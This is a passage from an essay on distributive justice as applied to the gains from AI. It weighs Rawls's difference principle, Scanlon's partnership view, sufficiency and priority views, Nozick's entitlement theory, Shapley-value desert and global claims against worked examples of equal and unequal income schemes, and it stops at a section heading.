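The claim that justice itself begins with equal shares is stronger than a rule for deciding under ignorance. In *The Presumption of Equality*, Stark (2018) doubts that equal moral worth can support it. A state that gave everything to the winner of a lottery with equal odds for all would also treat people as moral equals in one sense. She argues that if equal worth strictly required equal shares, no departure from them could be just, but if it does not, we need some further reason to start from equal shares rather than another division.

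Rawls (1999) gives a reason to start from equal shares in *A Theory of Justice*. He imagines people in an "original position", choosing principles for their society behind a veil of ignorance that hides their talents, their class and anything else that would let them favour themselves. Nobody in this position can reasonably expect more than an equal share of income and wealth or has grounds to accept less, so they begin with an equal division, which Rawls uses as a benchmark for judging other arrangements.

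Rawls sees no reason for the parties to reject an inequality that would give everyone more than equal shares would. They would refuse only if it upset them merely to know that others had more, and he assumes that envy does not move them. But because they start from equality, those who would gain least have a kind of veto, and anyone who would gain more must be able to justify the terms to them.

Many inequalities would pass this test, including Moderate and Steep, which both give everyone more than Equal. To choose among them, Rawls adds the difference principle, which requires inequalities to bring the greatest expected benefit to the least advantaged. The principle applies only in a society that secures equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity, and Rawls does not allow people to trade those liberties for income.

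The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought that the reason for starting from equal shares conflicts with the reason for departing from them. As Stark explains his objection, an equal division is supposed to be just because none of its inequalities come from morally arbitrary causes, such as being born with a marketable talent. But if talented people earn more because higher pay draws out their effort, talent is again causing inequality. A defender could say that luck fails to justify an inequality but does not make it unjust, so a benefit to the worst off can still justify it. Cohen replied that equal shares would then have no special claim to be the starting point, since a utilitarian distribution does not appeal to luck for its justification either.

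Stark thinks Rawls can escape both problems, but only by relying on the choice made in the original position. On this account, equal shares are just if no inequality would benefit everyone, and unjust if one would. Which case applies depends on facts about the economy, so one ideal can consistently require equality and permit departures from it. But the argument then has little force for people who see no reason to be bound by a choice they never made.

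Cheng (2020), in *Elements of Equality*, answers Cohen differently. He reads Rawls's principles as resting on reciprocity, the idea that all members of society should benefit from taking part in a fair system of cooperation. On this reading, Rawls never aimed to cancel the effects of luck.

### Equal claims on a joint product

Scanlon also looks to cooperation for the moral basis of the benchmark. He observes that people behind the veil choose equality because of how Rawls set up their situation, which leaves open why that situation is the right one for choosing principles of justice. Nozick complained that this setup excludes from the start the claims of people who are more talented or have produced or discovered something valuable.

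Scanlon compares society to a business partnership. If the partners have put in the same money and time, it seems fair to divide the profits equally. Rawls regards society as a cooperative venture for mutual advantage, and on Scanlon's reading its members have equal claims, at least prima facie, to what they produce together. Those claims can be overridden, for instance when unequal shares would benefit everyone.

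Scanlon finds the idea appealing but calls it quite radical. The business example persuades us because the partners have invested equally, but members of a society have not. Their equal claims would have to come from cooperating as members, however much each contributes. He doubts that most people who object to the incomes of the richest 1% have anything so radical in mind. They may worry about the effects of inequality, or they may think that executives and financiers get their huge incomes through corruption and rent seeking (capturing wealth without creating any).

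This position and the priority view both favour the worse off, but for different reasons. Suppose all the incomes in the example were ten times higher, so that each of the ninety received $800,000 under Moderate and $550,000 under Steep. Their need for the extra $250,000 would hardly be urgent, but their claim as partners would be as strong as before.

### Care or inheritance

People can have a claim to a share without being partners. The estate case that Scanlon borrowed comes from Dworkin's *What Is Equality?* (1981). One of the father's children is blind, another is a playboy with expensive tastes, a third wants to go into politics, a fourth is a poet with humble needs, and a fifth is a sculptor who works in expensive materials. Dworkin used the case to contrast equality of welfare, which would give these children different amounts, with equality of resources, which may well give them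 the same. He thought the blind child had a strong case for more and the playboy a weak one, with the politician and the sculptor in between.

Scanlon's two readings of the children's claims lead to different sums. Suppose the estate is worth $1 million and the blind child needs $300,000 of care. As joint heirs, the five children should each get $200,000. If the father owes them care, he might set aside the $300,000 first and divide the rest equally. The blind child would then get $440,000 and the others $140,000 each.

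When a government uses AI to improve a health service, it is meeting a duty of care, and sick people should get more of the benefit. A public fund that holds shares in AI companies on behalf of all citizens is more like a common inheritance, so equal dividends are the natural choice. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh base a universal claim to benefit partly on beneficence, which supports sharing according to need, and partly on humanity's common stock of knowledge, which supports treating the gains as an inheritance. The profits of a private AI company fit neither description until someone shows that the public has a claim on them, and whether it does depends partly on who contributed to AI.

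A society can also combine division by need with equal division. Suppose ten of the 100 people in the example each need $30,000 of care a year. Under Equal, society could first spend $300,000 of the $5 million on their care and then give everyone $47,000. Gosepath's presumption should work this way, with equal division applying to what remains after spending on need.

The comparison has an important limit, because the father's estate is worth $1 million however he divides it, while the size of the AI gains in the example depends on how they are divided. If letting one heir manage the estate for a larger share would make all the heirs richer, they would have the same reason to depart from equal division that people have in the original position.

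### From equal shares to Moderate

The ninety receive more under Moderate than under Equal or Steep, so the difference principle selects Moderate. The ten's much larger gain from moving to Steep does not change this result, because Rawls does not allow greater advantages for people in one position to outweigh disadvantages for those in another.

Rawls would call Steep unjust because the ninety would gain if the ten had less. Equal does not have this fault, though it falls short of the best arrangement. Rawls considers excess worse than falling short, other things equal, which seems to favour Equal over Steep. But the ninety are $5,000 better off under Steep than under Equal, so someone who looked only at the smallest share would prefer Steep.

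The argument began with equal shares and ended with ten people receiving five times as much as everyone else. Scanlon's test could also permit Moderate, but it still differs from the difference principle on how much the size of a loss matters. Suppose we changed Steep so that it paid each of the ninety $79,000. Each would receive only $1,000 less than under Moderate, and the ten would now have the stronger complaint on all four of the scales used earlier, including −1/income. The difference principle would still select Moderate. This looks too strict if we consider only how much $1,000 matters to someone with $80,000. It looks more reasonable if the ninety are partners, because the ten would be enlarging their own share of a joint product at their partners' expense.

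The two views also treat illness differently. The difference principle compares representative people in broad social positions, and Rawls measures their shares in goods such as income and wealth. He leaves out health because he classes it as a natural good. Someone whose care costs $30,000 a year is therefore just one of the ninety under the difference principle, but under Scanlon's test their complaint counts separately.

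The starting point matters most when nobody knows whether inequality increases the total. A person who accepts the benchmark would keep equal shares until someone gave a good reason to think inequality does increase it. Scanlon comes close to this view, because he holds that inequality is unfair when nobody can justify the institutions that produce it. But he objects to the institutions, so he does not have to say that the ten are holding something the ninety already had a claim to.

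### Equal shares when people can copy themselves

An equal share stays roughly the same size only if the number of recipients is fixed or changes slowly. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider what might happen if that number could change very fast. They assume that suitably designed AI could be conscious and that such digital minds could have moral status at least equal to ours. Because software is easy to copy, these minds could greatly outnumber humans well within a human lifetime, given enough hardware.

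Suppose one digital mind with full moral standing joins the 100 people under Equal, and that it and each of its copies make one new copy every month. Everyone still divides the same $5 million a year equally.

| Months | Digital minds | Annual share per head | Part of the total going to digital minds |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 | $49,505 | 1% |
| 5 | 32 | $37,879 | 24% |
| 10 | 1,024 | $4,448 | 91% |
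| 15 | 32,768 | $152 | 99.7% |

The shares are equal in every row. The copies' work might increase the total, but each copy would have to add about $50,000 a year to keep everyone's share from falling. Shulman and Bostrom think competition among such minds could instead push wages down towards the cost of running a machine, which may be too little for a human to live on. They conclude that an equal basic income could fall below what humans need to survive. Dividing the money according to how much good it would do would not protect humans either, if the same sum could buy a year of life for a digital mind or a day for a person.

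This is a problem for any guarantee paid per head, but especially awkward for people who start from equal shares. If the copies have full standing, each of them can ask Gosepath's question of why it should get less. The original 100 can reply that they object to a rule that lets anyone create new claimants at everyone else's expense. That objection is to the act of copying and does not imply that a copy counts for less.

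Some of the remedies that Shulman and Bostrom discuss work in this way. They ask what we would do if people could pour garden debris into a reactor and have a baby every few minutes. Societies would probably limit reproduction, through quotas or by requiring parents to post a bond large enough to support each child. At a 5% return, a bond would have to be $1 million to pay a copy $50,000 a year. Such rules restrict reproductive liberty, and bonds favour rich creators. But the rules are compatible with equal standing if they apply to both humans and digital minds with the same abilities, and if every mind receives a full share once it exists. A copy made illegally has done nothing wrong and should receive a full share too.

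Another proposal would make anyone who copies themselves share their voting power with the copies. This would prevent people from winning elections by multiplying, but it is harder to reconcile with equal standing. After ten months in the example, each digital mind would have 1/1,024 of a vote because of how it came into existence. Shulman and Bostrom suggest testing such arrangements by the principle that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. They think we might accept shared votes among humans who could duplicate themselves, in which case similar rules for digital minds may also be acceptable. But a copy who never chose to be one of 1,024 could reasonably object to having so little say.

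Openly favouring humans would be still harder to defend. Shulman and Bostrom consider whether we may put members of our own communities first, but they note that digital colleagues and advisers might be closer to us than distant human strangers. They also ask whether such favouritism would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. They are more sympathetic to a practical compromise that gives digital minds 99.99% of all resources and humans 0.01%. They think humans might find this at least 90% as desirable as keeping everything, because digital minds could make the total so large. If there were 9,999 digital minds for every human, this split would give everyone an equal share. With more digital minds than that, each human would receive more than an equal share.

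People might design digital minds to support such a compromise, so that it stays stable. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that engineering someone's consent may be wrong, but point out that programmers have to give a new mind some preferences. Under Scanlon's test, a digital mind built to be content with a small share might have the same complaint as one that resented it.

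## The case for a decent minimum or for putting the worst off first

An equal share can be too small to live on, as it would be for humans who had to divide $5 million a year with tens of thousands of digital minds. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used a simpler case in *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987). Ten people each need at least five units of some resource, such as a medicine, to survive, and there are only forty units. If they divide the units equally, each gets four and they all die, but if eight of them get five each, those eight live. Someone who thinks that everyone counts equally might therefore care whether people have enough, or how badly off they are, and not whether they have the same amount.

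### Enough for everyone

Frankfurt thought poverty troubles us because some people have too little, not because they have less than others. Timmer (2021), in *Justice, Thresholds, and the Three Claims of Sufficientarianism*, quotes his conclusion that if everyone had enough, it would be "of no moral consequence whether some ...". Frankfurt also thought a preoccupation with equality distracts people, because comparing your income with your neighbour's does not tell you how much you need for the life you want. On his account, people have enough money when they are content with what they have, or when it would be reasonable for them to be.

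Almost everyone agrees that bringing people up to some minimum is especially important. The sufficiency view is controversial because it also holds that inequality above that minimum does not matter.

If the threshold is $50,000 a year, everyone has enough under Equal, Moderate and Steep, so the view gives society no reason to choose one over another. If it is $60,000, only Moderate passes, because everybody falls short under Equal and the ninety fall short under Steep. Whether Steep passes depends on whether the threshold is above $55,000, and it is hard to see what could determine the threshold that precisely. The result also depends on whether we measure what people have before or after paying for care. If the threshold is $50,000 after paying for care, Equal and Steep fail for the person whose care costs $30,000 a year, and Moderate only just passes.

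*Freedom from Duress* defends a version of the view on which people have enough when they face no significant pressure against succeeding in the central areas of human life, such as health, housing, education, critical thought, respectful social relations and political freedom. It uses this standard instead of money or contentment. Its argument against using contentment compares two countries with the same overall welfare. In Succeedia, everyone has enough in all the central areas. In Squandaria, some people lack health care or education, but the parks are excellent and people get so much pleasure from counting blades of grass that it makes up the difference. Succeedia seems better. Similarly, unlimited AI entertainment might keep people content without giving them the medical care or education they lack.

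### Priority to the worse off

The priority view needs no threshold. *Equality and Priority* (Parfit 1997) introduces it with an example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who imagined having one healthy child and one with a painful disability. His family could move to a city, where the second child could get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the first child would flourish. Parfit uses numbers for how well off the first and second child would be, giving them 20 and 10 in the city and 25 and 9 in the suburb. A utilitarian would choose the suburb, because the first child gains five units there and the second loses only one. Nagel thought it more urgent to help the second child and called this an egalitarian decision.

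Parfit doubts that the urgency of helping the second child has to do with equality, since helping him would presumably be just as urgent if he had no healthy sibling. Parfit compares this to people finding it harder to breathe at high altitude. They are higher up than other people, but they would struggle just as much if nobody lived below them. Likewise, on the priority view, a person's own level of well-being matters, not how far it falls below other people's.

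The extra weight is limited, so a large enough benefit to someone better off can outweigh a small one to someone worse off. In Nagel's case, moving to the city would be justified only if a unit of benefit to the second child counted more than five times as much as a unit to the first. Parfit thinks there may be no precise answer to how much extra weight is right.

The priority view always ranks Equal last of the three schemes, because the other two give everyone more. How it ranks Moderate and Steep depends on the weights. If we add up everyone's gains and losses on scales like those used earlier, Moderate wins as long as an extra dollar counts less than about 74% as much when it goes to someone with twice the income. Above that figure, Steep wins. The threshold was about 38% when we compared complaints one at a time, so this test is much easier for Moderate to meet.

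Parfit separates two reasons why a dollar can count for less when it goes to a richer person. It usually does that person less good, and on the priority view, the same amount of good also matters less when it goes to someone better off. Suppose a dollar brings someone with twice the income 80% as much benefit. A utilitarian would then choose Steep. If each unit of that benefit also matters only 90% as much, the dollar counts for 72% as much, and someone who holds the priority view would choose Moderate.

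The priority view is also less strict than Rawls's difference principle. If Steep is altered to pay $79,000 to each of the ninety, it ranks above Moderate under a priority view on all four of the earlier scales, but Moderate still ranks higher under the difference principle.

### The levelling-down objection

Parfit distinguishes priority from equality mainly because of an objection to the view that it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others. If that view is right, removing inequality must be good in one way, however it happens. Suppose a natural disaster strips the better off of everything extra they had and helps nobody. Someone who holds this view must say that the disaster did some good, because it removed the inequality. They must also say that if half of a population is blind, blinding the other half would be an improvement in one way. Parfit thinks many people will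 find this monstrous or absurd.

The objection is that levelling down is not good in any respect, so pointing out that nobody recommends blinding people does not answer it. Parfit accepts that egalitarians also care about other things, including how well off people are, and can condemn levelling down on balance. But if society moved from Moderate to Equal, all 100 people would lose money, and according to the objection, the reduction in inequality would not make up for even a small part of that loss.

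Some egalitarians are not persuaded by the levelling-down objection. Parfit quotes the philosopher Larry Temkin, who says that a world where everyone is blind is better in one respect than a world where only some people are, though he would not blind anybody. Parfit thinks the objection has great force but is not decisive.

Egalitarians can avoid the levelling-down objection by saying that inequality is bad only when it results from injustice, but this limits what they can object to. Parfit imagines a time before anyone had crossed the Atlantic, when the two halves of the world's population did not know of each other. One half is at a well-being level of 100 and the other at 200. Nobody has wronged anyone, so an egalitarian who objects only to injustice has no ground for saying that it would be better if everyone were at 145. The priority view can explain why it would be better, even though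 the average would fall from 150 to 145, because the worse-off half's gain of 45 would count for more than the better-off half's loss of 55.

### O'Neill's reply

O'Neill (2008), in *What Should Egalitarians Believe?*, argues that this debate misses the most plausible reasons for caring about equality. He adopts Scanlon's objections about status and control and, drawing on Rawls and Nagel, adds that inequality weakens self-respect, encourages servility and damages fellowship among citizens. On this view, the relations produced by unequal shares are bad in themselves, but the gap in shares is not.

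Levelling down can then be good in one respect. O'Neill compares a society where half the people have a well-being of 100 and half have 150 with one where everyone has 99. If the first is affluent but divided by class, and the second has no masters or servants, then moving from the first to the second improves something even though everyone's well-being falls. He thinks that in most such cases some people gain in one respect, such as self-respect, while losing overall. He also claims that relations between equals might have a value that is not a benefit to anyone in particular. This claim is harder to accept, but the reply to the levelling-down objection works in most cases without it.

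O'Neill also describes a case in which the objection is correct. In a class society, half the people have a well-being of 150 and the other half have 100. Everyone then falls to 75, and the two groups take turns oppressing each other. People are now equally well off but treat one another no better, and O'Neill agrees that nothing about the change is good. So his reply does not save the view that inequality is bad in itself, but he rejects that view anyway.

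The case for Equal depends heavily on what O'Neill calls a deep social fact, that reducing large inequalities of condition almost always improves people's relations and that little else does. He finds this plausible but offers no measurements. If it is true, moving from Moderate to Equal would bring some benefit to weigh against the lost income. If a society could prevent domination while leaving the ten with $400,000 each, the case for Equal would be much weaker.

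O'Neill thinks a person can value both priority and equality, holding that benefits matter more when they go to the worse off and also that inequality corrupts relations between people. In Parfit's divided world only the concern for the worse off applies, because people who have never met cannot dominate or humiliate one another.

### A claim for everyone in the world

In 2022 the philosopher Iason Gabriel drew on Rawls's theory to argue that, because AI systems now help to run a society's main institutions, justice requires particular attention to how they affect the worst off. In July 2026 Gabriel and Kasirzadeh went further, defending as their central claim that everyone is entitled to benefit from AI. They mean a benefit that people can actually use, either directly or through an intermediary such as a health service. A free chatbot would not be enough for the two billion people who have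 no internet access.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh do not think any single argument proves this. Leaving aside the appeal to humanity's shared knowledge, their arguments differ in who they cover and in whether they still apply once people's needs are met.

The argument from human rights starts from rights to basic goods such as food, health care, shelter and education. Technology is often the best feasible way to provide these goods, so people who lack them have a claim to the technology. Everyone has these rights, but people who already have the goods can claim nothing more on this basis, so the argument has a cap, much like the sufficiency view. The cap may rise, since a society that can cheaply provide better medicine may owe its members more of it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh concede that AI is not yet necessary for securing most of these rights.

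Beneficence, the duty to do good, has no such cap. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh appeal to the principle that if we can achieve something extraordinarily good while giving up little ourselves, we ought to do it, which is more modest than the demanding utilitarian version. For example, after a Volvo engineer invented the three-point seat belt in 1959, the company let other manufacturers use it without paying royalties. The design has saved an estimated 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone.

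Building advanced AI is expensive. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that we should judge this cost relative to the enormous potential gains, but they acknowledge that some philosophers think the absolute cost always matters. Beneficence could support helping anyone, including people who already have enough, but if some people are very expensive to reach, the same money might do more good elsewhere. A duty to do good therefore does not obviously guarantee each person something.

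Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's argument from circumstances of birth is more egalitarian. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before age five than one born in a high-income country. It seems unfair for people to be worse off through no fault of their own, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think the fortunate have a responsibility to make the world fairer. They describe this argument as global and uncapped, because it applies whenever people have unequal prospects they did not choose. But a child born to rich parents in Norway would have little to claim on this ground. The argument is also open to the levelling-down objection, because it compares people. The unfairness would also disappear if Norwegian children began to die as often as children in sub-Saharan Africa.

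Finally, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh point to global economic institutions. People across the world trade under rules that others enforce, that they cannot easily escape and that profoundly affect their lives. Many philosophers think such a system has to be just, as a state does. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that the present one is not, citing the 650 million people who go hungry and trade rules that shelter industries in rich countries. Almost everyone lives under this system, though those it treats unjustly have the strongest claims. Whether these claims have a limit depends on what global justice requires. Some philosophers would apply Rawls's principles to the whole world, which would give the worst off a claim even after they had enough, while others would require only a decent minimum.

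None of this requires equal shares. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh write that everyone can have a claim to something significant even if some people have a claim to more, for example because they contributed more. They reject an exclusive right to the benefits but leave open how evenly to divide them. If the 100 people in the example were the whole world, all three schemes could satisfy the central claim.

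### Duties across borders

The example covers only 100 people in a rich country, but about one person in ten worldwide lives on the equivalent of less than $3 a day, or $1,095 a year. On the logarithmic scale, an extra dollar matters about 73 times as much to someone on that income as to one of the ninety under Moderate. Even on the square-root scale, it matters more than eight times as much. One per cent of the total under Moderate would be $112,000, enough to double the incomes of about 100 such people. On the priority view, sending this money abroad could easily be more urgent than settling how the 100 divide the rest.

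Parfit thinks the priority view naturally applies to everyone, because being badly off matters whichever country a person lives in. Views based on cooperation often cover fewer people. If equal claims arise only among people who produce something together, outsiders may have no claim to a share, however poor they are. Parfit notes that this restriction matters immensely in practice, since the largest inequalities are between countries.

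O'Neill's position falls in between. He thinks people can dominate or humiliate one another across borders, so inequality between countries can be objectionable even without a world government. The objection grows stronger the more the people interact. A country whose hospitals and courts depended on a foreign AI company would have a stronger objection than an equally poor country that rarely dealt with the company.

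Accounts differ on who should pay. On one that Gabriel and Kasirzadeh discuss, governments have the first duty to protect their own residents' rights, and if they fail, the duty passes to whoever is most able to help. On another, everyone has duties directly, including companies and individuals, but they may choose how to carry them out. Either way, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think the people who control advanced technology may acquire duties when governments do nothing. An AI company might reasonably object that it should have to do only its fair share. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite philosophers who think we must sometimes also do the share of those who fail to act, but this is less widely accepted than the duty to contribute a fair share. The objection is also weaker if the company can help at little cost, for instance by offering a medical model free in countries where it would have had few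 paying customers.

### The gap above the floor

Suppose we changed Steep again so that it paid each of the ten $100 million a year while the ninety still received $55,000. With a threshold of $50,000, the sufficiency view gives no grounds for objecting. According to Nielsen (2017), a standard complaint against such views is that they imply there is no injustice between the super-rich and people who barely have enough.

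One reply is that some large gaps leave people without enough of something other than money. *Freedom from Duress* argues that having much less than others can reduce a person's freedom in absolute terms, so in some areas of life everyone has enough only if they have equal or nearly equal amounts. Political freedom is a likely example, since a citizen with a vote and $55,000 may have little influence if ten others can each spend $100 million. This reply is convincing for such goods, which include many positional goods, but it means that the sufficiency view must require more than a floor on income.

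Defenders can also revise what they say about people above the threshold. Timmer argues that a sufficiency view need only give priority to benefits below the threshold, and can adopt any of several principles above it. With the original three schemes and a threshold of $50,000, a principle of equality would select Equal, making the worst off as well off as possible would select Moderate, and maximising total income would select Steep. This answers the charge of indifference, but the choice between the schemes then depends entirely on the added principle. A defender might instead set an upper limit on wealth. *Sufficiency, Limits, and Multi-Threshold Views* points out that the usual statement of the sufficiency view rejects equality and priority above the threshold but does not mention limits. *Why not More Equality?* identifies a further position, which is to remain agnostic about whether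 inequality above the threshold matters.

Burdens are harder for the sufficiency view to handle. According to *What is Wrong with Sufficiency?*, no existing version of the view gives a plausible account of how to share them among people who all have enough. Suppose society adopts Moderate and needs $900,000 a year for flood defences. It could take $10,000 from each of the ninety, leaving everyone with at least $70,000, or $90,000 from each of the ten, leaving them with $310,000 each. Both options keep everyone above a threshold of $50,000, so the sufficiency view cannot explain why the second would be better.

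The priority view can explain this, because a dollar matters more to the ninety. Its defenders will therefore want to narrow a gap above the floor whenever money taken from the top would do enough good lower down. But they object to a missed chance to help rather than to the gap itself, so they have no complaint about how rich the ten are if taxing them would only make their income disappear.

Under the priority view, a very large gap can even count in favour of a scheme. On the logarithmic scale, Moderate ranks above the original Steep. But if Steep pays each of the ten $100 million, their gains outweigh the losses of the ninety, whose incomes fall from $80,000 to $55,000, and Steep ranks higher. On the −1/income scale, no payment to the ten could justify that cut.

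## The case for leaving the gains with those who made them

The positions examined so far judge a scheme mostly by how much each person would receive. Libertarians think we also need to know how people came to have what they have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* gives an example with three people, A, B and C. Their incomes are 4, 22 and 13 in one distribution and 20, 8 and 8 in another. A utilitarian who looked only at the totals would choose the first, even if A were B's slave in it, with C as the overseer, and free in the second. Nobody could sensibly choose between the two without knowing about the slavery, which the incomes alone do not show. The table of Equal, Moderate and Steep likewise does not show who built the AI systems or who paid for them.

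### Nozick's entitlement theory

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) holds that people are equal in having the same rights against force, theft and fraud. A person is entitled to something if they justly acquired it when nobody owned it, or if someone who was entitled to it sold or gave it to them. If someone got it through theft or fraud, the victim may be due compensation. Nozick thought it was a mistake to treat goods as if they had appeared from nowhere and someone had to divide them up. On this view, if an AI company has paid for its chips, hired its engineers and found willing customers, the profits already belong to it.

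Nozick thought people could be entitled to gifts or gambling winnings they did not deserve, so his theory does not rest on desert.

His best-known argument asks readers to imagine that their favourite distribution is already in place. A million people then each pay 25 cents extra to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, who ends the season with $250,000, more than anyone else has. If the fans were entitled to their money and chose to give it to him, Nozick saw no way for a third party to acquire a claim to part of it. The same could happen to AI gains if society adopts Equal and each of the ninety then chooses to pay the ten a total of $1,000 a year for a better AI assistant. The ninety would then have $49,000 each and the ten would have $59,000 each. To restore equal shares, the government would have to forbid these purchases or keep taking the money back.

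Rawls replied that his principles apply to a society's basic institutions, not to each transaction. If the government announces its taxes in advance, Chamberlain knows when he signs his contract that he will keep only part of the money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers on Nozick's behalf that the economy changes unpredictably, so a government that wants to keep the worst off as well off as possible will have to change its rules unpredictably too. This could happen often if AI develops quickly. But governments also revise patent and company law as technology changes, so owners would face some unexpected changes even without redistribution.

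The philosopher Hillel Steiner pointed out that the argument works only against patterns that a government tries to maintain, and does not rule out a single assignment of holdings at the start (Mack 2026, *Notes to Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*). Sanders's proposed bill would make the largest AI companies pay a one-time tax of 50% of their equity (Avi-Yonah 2026, *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*). This tax would not need constant correction, but Nozick would still have objected, because the shares already have owners. He thought taxing earnings from labour was on a par with forced labour, since taking the earnings from some hours of work is like taking the hours.

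### Limits on ownership

Nozick did accept some limits on property. Adapting an idea from John Locke, he held that nobody may acquire an unowned thing if losing the freedom to use it leaves others worse off. The owner of the only water hole in a desert therefore may not charge whatever he likes. But a medical researcher who makes a new drug from easily available chemicals may set her own terms for selling it, because she has not deprived anyone of something they would otherwise have had.

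An AI company looks more like the researcher, since training a model on public text leaves the text there for others to read. This rule does not count losses from competition, so writers who lose income to AI have no complaint under it. Patents are different, because they stop other people from using what they might have invented for themselves. Nozick suggested that a patent should last roughly as long as it would have taken someone else to make the discovery. If a rival would have found a new training method within a year, a patent on it should last about a year.

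The theory also requires companies to compensate people for anything they took wrongfully. *Mining the commons* describes how AI companies scraped Wikipedia aggressively when they could have used its existing interfaces or negotiated access. The Wikimedia Foundation bore the server costs, and it began to pursue licensing deals after Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales publicly urged the companies in November 2025 to pay. If the scraping was wrongful, the foundation has a claim to compensation even on a libertarian view. That claim would cover the foundation's particular costs, but it would not give everyone a share of the profits.

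### Incentives

People often defend large rewards by saying that investors and engineers would do less without them. This is an argument about consequences, and it can justify different rewards than an argument about entitlement would. If the ten would do the same work for $300,000 a year as for the $400,000 they get under Moderate, the incentive argument gives no reason to leave them the other $100,000, whereas Nozick would say it is theirs if customers paid it willingly. Nozick did mention that private property makes an economy more productive, but only to show that owners do not leave other people worse off.

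Incentives also matter for people outside the AI companies. Farboodi, Golrezaei and Shahshahani (2026) ask in *Market Design for AI* how a market for training material could allow technological progress while still giving people a reason to create good work. If a company could use all of this material for free, it might have more to invest, but people might create less work worth training on.

The argument protects some profits more than others. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) study how governments could raise revenue as AI reduces the role of labour. According to a summary, *Korinek & Lockwood — Public Finance in the Age of AI*, they would spare the normal return on investment and heavily tax the extra income from owning something in fixed supply, such as land, radio spectrum or a unique dataset. Taxing land does not reduce the amount of it. Datasets are a less certain case, because a company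 that expects the tax may not assemble another.

Some opponents of new AI taxes dispute the economic facts. Michel, in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, rejects the common claim that the tax code favours capital over labour. Economists could settle that dispute without deciding whether Nozick's theory of rights is correct.

### What AI companies deserve

Another view is that people should get what they deserve, which depends on what they contribute. In *AI distribution and Shapley value*, Mulligan (2026) summarises his paper "What Do AI Companies Deserve?", which uses this view to argue against AI companies keeping all of their income, though it may sound like a defence of their profits. He argues that they do not deserve all of it because they did not contribute all of the algorithms and training data, and he thinks the part they deserve is plausibly small.

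Mulligan separates the contributions with the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. A contributor's Shapley value is the average amount they add when they join a project, taken over every order in which the contributors could join one at a time. If a developer and a public body that owns the training data can produce 100 together and nothing apart, the first to join adds nothing and the second adds 100. Each is second in one of the two possible orders, so each gets credit for 50.

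*An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024) explains that the Shapley value is the only method that distributes all of the value, gives equal credit for equal contributions, gives none to anyone who contributes nothing, and lets us add up a person's credit from separate projects.

The results depend heavily on who counts as a separate contributor and what each could do without the others. In every row of this invented example, the contributors together produce 100.

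| Situation | Credit to developers | Credit to data owners |
|---|---:|---:|
| One developer and one data owner, each necessary | 50 | 50 |
| The same, but the developer could produce 60 with its own data | 80 | 20 |
| Two developers, either of which could do the work | 33 | 67 |
| Two data owners, both necessary | 33 | 67 |
| Two data owners, either of which would be enough | 67 | 33 |

Mulligan's general point holds in every row, since the developers never deserve the full 100. Whether they deserve only a small part is harder to establish. Goldstein and Salib (2026) report that AI companies now compete to build the best virtual environments in which their models can learn by doing, rather than to gather the most training data. If so, the second row may become more realistic. The shares are also hard to calculate in practice, because the number of possible groups doubles with each new contributor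 and exceeds a million with twenty. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) describes exact calculation as intractable at scale and uses an approximation.

It is also doubtful that the Shapley value measures desert. It measures the difference that someone's participation makes, so the public body in the example gets 50 for owning data that other people may have written. Scanlon objects similarly to paying people their marginal product, the difference that one more unit of their work makes to output. According to Mises Wire's *Why Care about Inequality?*, a libertarian review of his 2018 book, he argues that this need not match what a person has produced. The review replies that his idea of production is too narrow, since coordinating others' work is also productive. Nozick also distinguished making a difference from producing something, but he did not need to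 measure either, because he accepted whatever people agreed to in voluntary exchanges.

Even if the measure is sound, it may lead to very unequal shares. Suppose the ten are the developers and the total is $11.2 million, as under Moderate. If the public gets credit for half and divides it equally among all 100 people, and the developers split the other half equally, each of the ninety receives $56,000 and each developer $616,000. For the ninety to receive $80,000 each, the public would need credit for about 71%.

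Mulligan would collect the public's part through a tax on the ability of AI systems. Governments cannot observe how able a person is, so they tax what people earn, which discourages extra work. Mulligan argues that governments can observe the ability of an AI system. A tax set by ability would not rise when a company used the system more, so it would not discourage use. But in his model the tax reduces the profits of relatively able systems to a common level, which might give companies less reason to build them.

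### The global tree of knowledge

Mulligan tries to separate people's contributions, but Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think this can't be done in detail, and they see that as a reason to let everyone benefit. They describe human knowledge as a global tree, made of what earlier generations discovered and what people contribute now. For example, modern AI depends on work in logic that Leibniz and Boole did centuries ago. No company could have created all of this knowledge by itself.

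Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's first argument treats science as a practice that continues across generations, in which those who draw on the common stock of knowledge should add to it. Developers can do this by publishing their discoveries, but publishing can be dangerous when a technology could cause serious harm. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think developers can also give back by spending some of their returns on the education and health of the people who will carry on the practice.

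The second argument concerns people who contribute today, such as teachers, transport workers, rare earth miners and taxpayers who fund research. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that companies already pay wages and taxes but doubt that everyone gets a fair return. There is some evidence for this in the market for data. Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026) analysed 73 public data deals and found that most of the value went to aggregators, while documented royalties for creators rounded to zero.

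Campaigners draw various conclusions from this shared inheritance. The AI Pledge for Humanity, with more than a thousand signers, calls for a permanent and unconditional income for everyone. Jacobin's *AI Is a Product of Humanity. Humanity Should Own AI* (2026) argues that people are owed control of AI as well as a share of the profits. The claim to control needs a further argument, because a supplier can be owed money without being owed a vote. RadicalxChange's *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* (2026) reports a narrower proposal, made in a 2021 memo to Anthropic's leadership, to pay data producers a fraction of the profits from the models they helped to train.

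### Benefits nobody asked for

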